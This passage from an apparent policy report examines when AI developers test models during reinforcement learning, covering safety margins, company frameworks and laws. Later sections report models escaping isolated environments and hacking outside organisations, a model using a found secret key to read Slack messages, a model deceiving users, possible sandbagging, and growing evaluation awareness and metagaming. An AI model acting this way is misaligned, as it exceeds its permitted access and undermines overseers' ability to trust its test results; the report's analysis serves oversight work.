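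However, a locked model is an imperfect substitute for a checkpoint from before RL, because it already has the full ability and training only has to reveal it. A real checkpoint may still have to learn to combine skills or recover from mistakes. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their method doesn't measure what a very large fine-tuning run could teach a model.

Fine-tuning can also help to predict abilities that haven't appeared yet. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. Fine-tuning on the task made the improvement appear in smaller models. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would succeed. They forecast the effect of more pretraining, not of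 RL, but an evaluator could try the same approach with a series of RL checkpoints.

Qu's results suggest that light fine-tuning might warn of what RL could do, but might also overstate the risk. After fine-tuning on 100 combined examples, Qwen3's pass@64 rose from zero to 18%, so an evaluator would have concluded that the skill was within reach. RL then confirmed this by raising the model's pass@1 to 45%, but the same RL without those examples left the model at zero. The fine-tuning test would have been a false alarm for a developer who planned to use RL alone, but a valid warning if outsiders could fine-tune the model themselves.

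Li and Liu point out that improvement after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model already had the ability or training created it. A forecaster may not need to know which. If a few hundred examples are enough to produce the improvement, the developer should assume that a much longer RL run could have a similar effect.

### When does elicitation put a limit on risk?

A developer would like to claim that a model can't do worse harm than the test suggests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what that claim requires. The evaluator chooses a measure of harm, builds a safe task that resembles the harmful one, gets the model to do as well as it can on that task, and works out an upper limit for the real harm. The limit is wrong if the model could have done much better on the safe task.

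For misuse by people, the argument holds only if the evaluators are at least as good at getting results from the model as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who try to misuse a model. The contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might try it, but they couldn't stand in for all the world's AI researchers, whose methods keep improving.

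Redwood Research therefore restricts the argument to a model and surroundings that stay fixed, and suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. A checkpoint before RL doesn't meet that condition, because the developer is about to change the model. The upper limit found by the test would still hold after RL only if the evaluator's fine-tuning brought out at least as much ability as all the remaining RL. A few hundred demonstrations are unlikely to do that when a run like Xiaomi's includes 750,000 attempts.

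More demonstrations might not solve the problem, because they are expensive and a model's best way to do a task may differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained only to imitate those experts might never learn to do this, even though frequent checking works. RL lets a model find its own methods, but it may miss good ones when there are very many possibilities. A model might also deliberately underperform during such training, so the test would miss what it could do.

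Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect, though. Redwood Research accepts some underperformance if the developer leaves a safety margin for it. The right size for that margin depends on how wrong earlier forecasts have been.

### Setting a safety margin

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it can complete 60% of a set of cyberattack tasks. One model has finished SFT and will now go through RL. Results from earlier models suggest that RL will add 20 percentage points. With no margin for error, the developer would add the safeguards if the model scored 40% or higher before RL.

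The forecast might be wrong, and the early score is only an estimate. If the typical error (the standard error) is 6 points for the forecast and 4.5 points for the test, the two combine to

√(6² + 4.5²) = 7.5 points.

Say the developer will accept a 5% chance that a model it clears ends up above 60%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the margin is 1.645 times the combined error, or about 12 points. The score at which to act is then

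threshold − forecast gain − margin = 60 − 20 − 12 = 28%.

If a model attempts each of n tasks once and completes a share p of them, the test's standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 tasks and a score near 28%, this is the 4.5 points used here, and 400 tasks would halve it.

Testing again halfway through RL would leave less to forecast. In this example, the remaining gain is 8 points, with a standard error of 2.

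| When the developer tests | Tasks | Forecast gain | Forecast error | Test error | Margin | Act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 100 | 20 | 6 | 4.5 | 12 | 28% |
| Halfway through RL | 100 | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 9 | 43% |
| Halfway through RL | 400 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 47% |

At the halfway point, the small number of tasks causes more uncertainty than the forecast does, so it is worth adding tasks to the test. After SFT, the forecast causes more of the uncertainty, so adding tasks helps less.

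The error estimate has to come from similar forecasts. If the developer used only the 2 points that Khatri and colleagues suggest, it would act only if a model scored at least 38% after SFT. A model that scored 37% would pass, but with the larger errors assumed here, it would have a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold after reinforcement learning. The 2-point figure is how much a fitted ceiling varied across three runs of the same recipe on familiar mathematics problems. It doesn't cover a new model, a different kind of task or a small test.

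A model that scores 28% after SFT will probably score near 48% after reinforcement learning, and it has about a 95% chance of staying below the threshold. Halting the run at 28% would therefore usually be a mistake. Scheduling another test or preparing stricter security is easier to justify, because a false alarm then wastes little. If the developer will accept only a 1% chance of missing a dangerous model, it has to act at 23%.

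Companies also refer to such margins in their safety policies, sometimes without explaining how the margins were chosen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for more detail about the forecasts behind one company's "safety buffer". Publishing past forecasts next to the final scores would let outsiders check whether a margin was large enough.

The calculation is least reliable for a model that scores near zero. In Qu's experiment, Gemma gained 48 points, while the two Qwen models, which had the same starting score, gained nothing. An average of past gains would have been wrong for all three. If the forecast had been 20 points with a standard error of 6, Gemma's gain would have exceeded it by more than four standard errors, which is beyond any ordinary margin. For a checkpoint that fails a dangerous task but performs its components well, the developer would do better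 to sample many more attempts, including on the tasks that RL will use, and to test again soon after RL begins.

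## When do companies and laws require testing?

The leading AI developers have generally committed to test their most capable models before release, and to test again if they think a model has become much more capable. Their policies do not require testing just because an RL run has ended. Laws in the European Union and California similarly leave it largely to the developer to judge whether further training has changed a model enough to need a new assessment.

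Earlier policies set fixed triggers for testing, such as a fourfold increase in compute or three months passing, but developers have since dropped most of them. A trigger based on raw compute would almost never have applied to an RL run as small as Xiaomi's. But under the newer wording, a developer may have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing.

### What the companies have promised

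*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing of evaluations as a feature that company policies share. The policies typically include evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. They differ in what makes a test compulsory.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold the company has not already prepared for. It gives four examples:

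- a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- an agent, even one for internal use only, that is substantially more capable than earlier systems;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its parameters;
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

More RL on an existing model could fall under the last of these, but OpenAI can't know a gain is unexpectedly large until it measures the gain. Under the framework, OpenAI also assumes that a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

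OpenAI mainly tests the model it intends to deploy. Evaluators use its most powerful settings, the best available harness and a helpful-only version. If OpenAI plans to publish the parameters, they may also fine-tune the model. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Under OpenAI's framework, if the company expects that a model in development could pose a severe risk before release, it selects "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess. The framework does not specify whether that checkpoint should come before or after RL, so a poor forecast could lead the company to test too early or not at all.

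OpenAI tested Astra during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of evaluations in early August, the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. By September 1, OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as at release, so the August result mattered even before release.

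Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, and includes capability evaluation results for each one.

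Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, either because the model might act against human intentions in high-stakes work or because it could automate research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

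The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when training ends or staff begin using the model, so the rule doesn't guarantee a test before internal use. It also doesn't cover weapons. If RL made an internal model much better at biology but no riskier in the other two respects, Anthropic would not have to publish anything until the next release or report. In practice, Anthropic does more than the rule requires, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it reviews models before deploying them internally.

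The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to regularly evaluating its most powerful models and those that might show an exceptional increase in capability, with some assessment before and during training where appropriate. The company sets "alert thresholds" below the capability levels it considers dangerous, so that a model should not reach those levels before the next round of tests. This safety margin works only if it is larger than the capability gain from any RL between tests.

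Microsoft's February 2025 framework is more specific about when the company tests. Microsoft looks for early signs of dangerous capabilities during pretraining, after pretraining, and before deployment, and examines a model more closely if it finds them. The pre-deployment check would normally come after RL, but a model that went through several RL runs before deployment might not be checked between them.

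In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer of open-weight models, published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It calls for risk analysis from before a model's development to after its deployment. Like most of the Western policies, it sets a general schedule rather than a rule for particular training runs.

### How compute and time triggers came and went

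The first policies set numerical thresholds for testing. Most used "effective compute", which accounts for improvements in training methods as well as increases in computation. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

| Policy | Growth in effective compute that triggered a test | Time that triggered a test |
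|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of accumulated improvements |

These numbers made sense when most progress came from larger pretraining runs. Researchers had found that a model's ability to predict text improves smoothly as pretraining compute grows, so a developer could test at regular steps and expect few surprises in between. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also called for tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough, which might not show up in a count of computation alone.

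The time limits were meant to cover all other improvements, including fine-tuning, new tools and better prompting. Anthropic said in 2024 that it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

By April 2025 OpenAI had replaced its compute trigger with a broader test of whether a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold. In the new framework, OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could bring out new capabilities with less training than before. Google DeepMind also replaced its sixfold target with regular testing in the 2025 versions of its framework.

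Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, dropped the company's numbers and changed the consequences of a test. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic now uses test results in a published assessment, where it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

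Anthropic's current policy no longer uses effective compute to decide when to test a model. It uses the measure only to define a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which is a sign that AI may be automating AI research. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute, doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold increase in a year.

### Would a compute trigger notice a short RL run?

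Xiaomi's run used at most about 0.9% as much compute as pretraining. A developer could do more than 110 runs of that size on the same model before its total raw compute doubled, and more than 330 before it quadrupled.

A three-month limit between tests would be only slightly better. Each of Xiaomi's runs took under six days, so a developer could finish 15 runs of that length in a row before the next test.

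Effective compute might reflect what raw compute misses, if the developer calculates it from test scores. Xiaomi's Pro and Flash models provide a rough illustration. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations for Pro and 4.3 × 10²⁴ for Flash, a ratio of 1.75. Before RL, Pro led Flash by 9.7 points on the programming test DeepSWE.

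Suppose that every 1.75-fold increase in compute is worth 9.7 points. The 17 points that Flash gained from RL would then correspond to

1.75^(17.0 / 9.7) ≈ 2.7 times as much effective compute.

Pro's 14.2 points would correspond to about 2.3 times. Both gains would have met OpenAI's old twofold trigger, but not Anthropic's fourfold one or Google DeepMind's sixfold one.

This conversion is crude because it rests on two models and one test, and the models' earlier training could explain part of the difference between them. On another test, the same RL might convert to a much larger or smaller figure. The conversion also requires testing the model after RL, so it can help a developer decide whether to run expensive evaluations but not whether to run cheap ones.

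The problem also affects large developers. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users and exceeded its instructions more often than its predecessor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to put the same base model through further RL and build later models from it. Those models could behave quite differently from the cancelled one, but a trigger based on pretraining compute would not distinguish between them.

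### Choosing which training runs to test

The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining methods. A developer with many research groups might set a basic compute threshold and skip the full assessment for models below it, except specialised ones such as models trained mainly on biological sequences. The developer would also look for individual runs that might produce a large jump in capability. The advice explicitly includes post-training runs among these, which makes it more useful for RL than the old compute triggers were.

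Signs of a possible jump include a new training method, a new type of input, a large compute budget and plans to make the model a flagship product. Safety staff would need to know about the run in advance to use these signs. That is easier if they work with the researchers who plan it, although the Forum also notes that most developers keep the two teams separate to make assessments more objective.

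During training, the developer can run cheap automated tests that the Forum calls leading indicators. If scores rise much faster than in earlier models, evaluators investigate at once. An unexpectedly low score may also need investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

Full assessments take longer. The Forum estimates that benchmark comparisons take a few days, and that a closer look at whether a model removes an obstacle to serious harm takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. A developer could therefore start testing a checkpoint before RL and finish a run like Xiaomi's before the results came in. Quick tests at several points during the run would give earlier warning, and the developer could save the slower assessment for a later checkpoint.

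The Forum recommends thorough testing near the end of development for models that show large jumps in capability. If early signs suggest little risk, a developer may begin a limited release, such as early access for trusted partners, while testing continues. The developer can withdraw access if it finds signs of misuse, but being able to withdraw access offers less protection against theft or an agent that acts on its own.

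The Forum also advises comparing models at similar stages of development, since a new model that has not been through RL may score below an older one that has.

### Which checkpoints do companies test?

The system cards that companies publish with new models show that they often test a version that differs from the one they release. For example, Anthropic disclosed that several biology results for Claude Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and it based its final judgement partly on the trend across snapshots.

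Testing several snapshots shows whether scores are still rising, which a single test cannot. If scores level off over the last few snapshots, a little more training is unlikely to change the conclusion, but if they are still rising, the earlier result needs a larger margin. Readers can check this themselves only if the company publishes scores on the same test for more than one snapshot.

According to its December 2024 system card for the reasoning model o1, OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability evaluations and external red-teaming (attempts by outsiders to provoke harmful behaviour) on a near-final checkpoint. The released version received further post-training, which improved how well it followed instructions and formats. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the base model had not changed and the improvements were small.

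The judgement was plausible for tests of knowledge, since learning to follow a format doesn't teach a model much biology. It is less certain for agents, because following a tool's format more reliably can make a large difference on a long task. Repeating a sample of the long tasks on the released version would have shown, with modest effort, whether the judgement held for agents.

OpenAI announced its August result for Astra while the model was still in development, so the public learned of a possible dangerous capability before the company had decided on a release. Anthropic has also begun to report on models before release. Its August Risk Report discusses how it covers unreleased models, which a system card for a product launch would normally leave out.

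### How firm are the commitments?

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored 12 policies against 65 criteria in December 2025. The median score in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was 18%. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A policy that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are not surprising. SaferAI also scored what companies promise in their policies, and they may do more or less in practice. Its scores for Anthropic predate the February 2026 revision.

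SaferAI found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left outsiders unable to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments. Vague rules about when to test create the same problem. Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable" or has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, but anyone with access to the training records can check whether a developer tested after a fourfold increase in compute.

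SaferAI argues that developers should keep checking a model's safeguards throughout the model's life, because a better harness or a new method of attack can make them inadequate even when nobody retrains the model. Under its framework, OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what the model can do and reassesses when elicitation methods improve. Anthropic's regular reports also allow for later changes, since they cover all public models and not only new ones.

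### What the law requires

Three laws now make parts of these policies legally required, or soon will. All three use compute thresholds to define which models or developers they cover, though the companies have mostly stopped using compute to decide when to test.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
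| When testing is due | Before the model goes on the EU market, with lighter tests at other points | At the times set by the developer's own published framework; results due by deployment | Much as in California, from January 2027 |
| Does internal use count? | Only in some cases | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| What triggers a new assessment? | A material change, including one from further post-training | A "substantially modified" version, as the developer defines it | Much as in California |

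The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to evaluate it. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice the European Commission published in July 2025.

The code requires a full risk assessment before a provider places a model on the EU market. It also calls for lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that the provider chooses, which can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or the tools available to the model. A provider could therefore name the end of each RL run as a trigger point.

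OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company complies with the code and with California's law, gives two examples of trigger points: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. Neither would necessarily lead to a test when an RL run ends, unless the company already suspected that the run had changed the model's risks.

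If a material change undermines the original case for releasing a model, the provider must reassess the model and update its report to the EU. OpenAI says further post-training could be such a change. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

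The EU's rules generally begin to apply when a provider puts a model on the market. They usually don't cover purely internal use, although they can if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others. A developer might therefore use a new RL checkpoint for its own research for months before the full assessment is due.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state, normally every three months.

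The law requires a large developer to describe its own methods and follow them, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It must also explain how it decides that a modification is substantial. A company could set a demanding standard, such as any rise of five points on a cyberattack test, or a vague one.

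SaferAI notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because it is much easier to prove that a developer missed a test it had promised to run on every tenth RL checkpoint than to prove that it failed to test "as appropriate".

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written legal compliance documents that are separate from their older voluntary policies. OpenAI says its framework covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic's version for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's stronger promises about internal models remain voluntary.

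As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but its rules on when assessments must happen are much the same.

SB 53 explicitly counts RL towards its compute threshold, but this rarely changes which models the law covers. An RL run that adds 0.9% to a model's training compute can take the model past the threshold only if earlier training had already brought it to about 99% of the threshold.

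A fixed threshold can also miss a capable model. By the estimate above, Xiaomi pretrained Pro with about three-quarters of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and RL added little. The finished model could reproduce 94% of the software flaws in CyberGym. This compute alone would not bring the model to the Commission's attention, though mid-training and other stages would add to the total, and the Commission can designate a model on other grounds.

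Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed earlier and stricter checks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the plan, which would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Developers would lose much of their discretion. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether a new RL run on an old base model counts as training a new model.

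### What if someone else does the reinforcement learning?

A company can also apply RL to another developer's general-purpose model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, the company becomes the provider of the modified model, and therefore responsible for it, if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission calls this threshold an "indicative criterion", meaning that it is a guide.

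If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Few RL runs by outsiders will come near this threshold. One third of Pro's pretraining compute is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 37 to 56 times what Xiaomi used for its own RL. At the same cost per operation, an outsider would spend roughly $100 million to $150 million before becoming a provider.

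An outsider could therefore repeat Xiaomi's entire RL run, with a much larger share of hacking tasks, and stay below 3% of the limit. The rules for general-purpose models would not require them to evaluate the resulting model for dangerous capabilities. Other laws, such as those against cybercrime, would still apply to anyone who used the model to do harm.

The one-third rule does protect small companies that adapt a model for harmless purposes, such as answering questions about tax. Without a lower limit, each might have to carry out the same risk assessment as the original developer. But compute is a poor way to distinguish these companies from someone who trains a model to attack computer systems, because both can achieve a lot with very little of it.

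California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so most outsiders would not face them, however much RL they did. For now, the original developer is usually the only party with both a duty to test and the means to do it, and it must test before it knows what others will train the model to do.

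## Can testing wait until reinforcement learning is finished?

Some testing can wait. Only tests of the finished model show what the public will get, and thorough tests are too slow and expensive to repeat at every checkpoint. But a model can become hazardous while its developer is still training it, testing it or letting staff use it, and a test just before release comes too late for those risks. OpenAI faced this problem with its Astra model in August 2026.

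Waiting can also make test results harder to trust, because some models reason more about tests and graders as reinforcement learning (RL) goes on.

### Reasons to wait

Later training can change a model so much that early test results no longer apply to the version the company releases. Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints, as Xiaomi found, so a developer that reacted to every change would sometimes be reacting to noise.

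It would also be impractical to repeat a full set of dangerous-capability tests every few days during RL. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes biology tests built on unpublished laboratory data, including measurements of 411 variants of a human protein, with thresholds informed by a survey of 14 outside experts. Security specialists tested whether Astra could break into a well-protected browser and operating system. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints and two versions with safeguards.

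Waiting can even improve a test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that its training data included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so the test could not have been built in the spring.

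A developer that leaves testing until the end may have little time for it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

### The warning about Astra

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI's Astra model was not involved, but it had worrying results of its own within weeks.

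On August 7, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI did not name the tests or give scores. It described Astra only as an upcoming model, so it is unclear how far training had progressed. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

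OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. The smaller-scale tests covered the models' behaviour and the company's safeguards, and the post included no new cyber scores. Some training and evaluation of Astra already met the new rules, but much other work with it was still on hold.

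By September 1, OpenAI had the ExploitBench results. On the newer test, Astra had also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led tests, it had found unknown flaws in both the browser and the operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it two days later with extra safeguards and tighter limits on its most advanced cyber skills.

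The September post doesn't give the training stage of the Astra version used in the cyber tests. But it includes results from a behaviour test that, according to the system card, OpenAI built after Astra had finished training. Training had therefore ended by September 1, though some of the cyber tests may have used an earlier version.

OpenAI paused RL only partly in response to Astra. In August it cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. In September it said the two-week pause followed the break-in and gave it time to secure its training systems. The larger runs it held back for longer were for future versions of Astra, and it restarted the largest on August 28.

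OpenAI had an early, imprecise warning 25 days before it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and 27 days before release. If the company had waited for a release test, it could have spent most of that time working with a Critical model under weaker rules. These dates don't show whether a test before RL would have given the same warning.

### What can go wrong before release

During RL on agent tasks, a model takes many thousands of actions with tools on the developer's own machines. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. A developer may therefore be running a model that can already hack well but has not yet learned to respect limits.

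On September 20 an OpenAI research model, still in training and supposedly offline, reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rules had asked staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

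OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. It has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, though people still have to decide to give the order.

Testing is itself risky, because evaluators often switch off safeguards and set difficult hacking tasks. A few days after the Hugging Face break-in, three of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation environment and hacked outside organisations. Earlier testing therefore requires secure test environments earlier too.

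Once staff start using a model, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. To estimate the risk, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. A monitoring system flagged 34 of the responses (0.063%) for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

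That rate is low, and less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But if a company's staff gave a model 10,000 such tasks a day, they could expect about six of these actions each day. A test of hacking skill would not have found this problem, because the problem is what the model does with access it already has.

A developer could try to avoid early capability tests by applying its strictest security to every large training run. OpenAI has moved in this direction and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Strict security makes it less important to know the exact day on which a model crosses a threshold. But a model can escape an isolated environment, as the September model did, so the developer still needs an idea of how well the model can hack to judge how far to trust the isolation.

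Strict security also takes substantial resources. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. It required monitoring of all RL and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and extended this to every use of Astra with tools after the early results came in. Developers can use a quick capability test to identify which models need strict security.

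### The reviews OpenAI added

OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests for Astra that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff could generally use the model as a coding agent. In November, OpenAI described a three-stage system for its frontier models.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
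| Internal deployment | Staff, for practical work | The model's alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |

An OpenAI model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. At each stage, the company evaluates the model and its safeguards to determine whether the safeguards are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

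The review before internal deployment is important because staff can start using a model long before its release. It helps less during the research stage, when a model may gain a dangerous ability in the middle of an RL run, weeks before anyone proposes to let staff use it. The company would need to test the model during the run to notice this.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four outside evaluators access to resources such as checkpoints and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give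 outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### Do models recognise tests more often as training proceeds?

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of checkpoints from part of the RL that made its o3 model better at difficult tasks. This RL came before any safety training. Some of the tests measured alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. On these, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks, which measured ability.

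The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade, reward or monitor it. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. Metagaming increased on both the alignment tests and the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

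These figures count only what o3 wrote down. They may also miss some cases because o3 began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, which the researchers noticed only after reading many responses. OpenAI studied only o3 in depth, though it saw similar increases in newer RL runs. For Astra, it reports a slight increase in metagaming during training that varied between datasets.

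The Allen Institute published checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3's training, so researchers can study the whole process. They gave checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model 444 harmful requests, eight times each, and had another model check its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the responses with written reasoning contained such a remark. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), dropped sharply after preference tuning and rose again during RL. Between steps 50 and 2,300 of RL, it grew about 1.5 times on average across five sets of requests, and between 2 and 2.5 times on one of them.

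Imitation probably explains the high rate during SFT. The researchers found 6,735 requests that appeared in the training data for both SFT and preference tuning. In the SFT data, 21% of the example answers mentioned a possible test. In the preference data, 8% of the better answers and 1.6% of the worse ones did. Preferring the better answers should increase such remarks, so the drop at that stage is still puzzling. The cause of the rise during RL is also unknown, because the institute did not publish the model's attempts.

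A comparison by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute also suggests that RL increases the rate. It nearly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of RL.

The Olmo evidence has limits. Each checkpoint provided the equivalent of only about 200 independent responses for each of the five sets of requests, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. All the requests were harmful, so the results are weak evidence about tests of ability. Some of the remarks described a user probing the model's limits rather than a formal evaluation. The largest companies also train their models quite differently from Olmo.

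### Effects on behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Goodfire and the AI Security Institute found that models mentioned being tested in about 3–6% of responses to safety tests, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. Part of that difference may be because openly harmful requests prompt both refusals and suspicions of a test. When the Olmo researchers compared responses to the same request, the difference varied a lot between checkpoints, though it seemed to grow during RL.

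Even if awareness of being tested caused the whole difference in refusals, it would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.1 points (3% of responses × 3 points) to 1.1 points (6% of responses × 18 points). The effect could be much larger for a model that shows this awareness more often. Apollo found that Astra showed it in 41.1% of responses at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. If half of responses were affected, an 18-point difference would add 9 points to the refusal rate.

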